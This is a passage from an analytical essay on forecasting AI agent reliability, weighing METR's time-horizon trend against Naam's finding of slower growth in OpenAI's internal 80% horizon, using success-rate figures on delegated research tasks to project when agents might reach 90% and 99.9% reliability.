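A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's recently have, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark, which would make little difference to a ten-year forecast. The gap therefore matters less than Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

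One reply is that these figures describe messy tasks at one moment, and that agents are getting better at those too. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. But researchers were delegating a different mix of tasks by October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

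Over those seven months, the odds of success nearly tripled on the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold on the longer ones, although the increase from 23% to 46% is only 0.15 of a nine. Once failures are rare, tripling the odds cuts the failure rate to about a third, so each later nine would take 13 to 15 months if that pace continued, which is within the range METR's trend implies. The agents would then complete 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks in early 2028 and 99.9% in the autumn of 2030, about five years before Karpathy's decade ends.

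However, the same four percentages can support Naam. If we fit METR's curve to them, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The calculation is rough because it extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, and rounding alone could shift the 80% figures by several minutes. But it shows how agents could quickly learn to do longer tasks while barely becoming more reliable on short ones, as people who believe in the march of nines would expect.

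Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Like faulty test questions, they would limit the measured success rate. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would hardly rise however much the agents improved. A company in that position would gain more from describing its tasks better than from waiting for a more reliable model.
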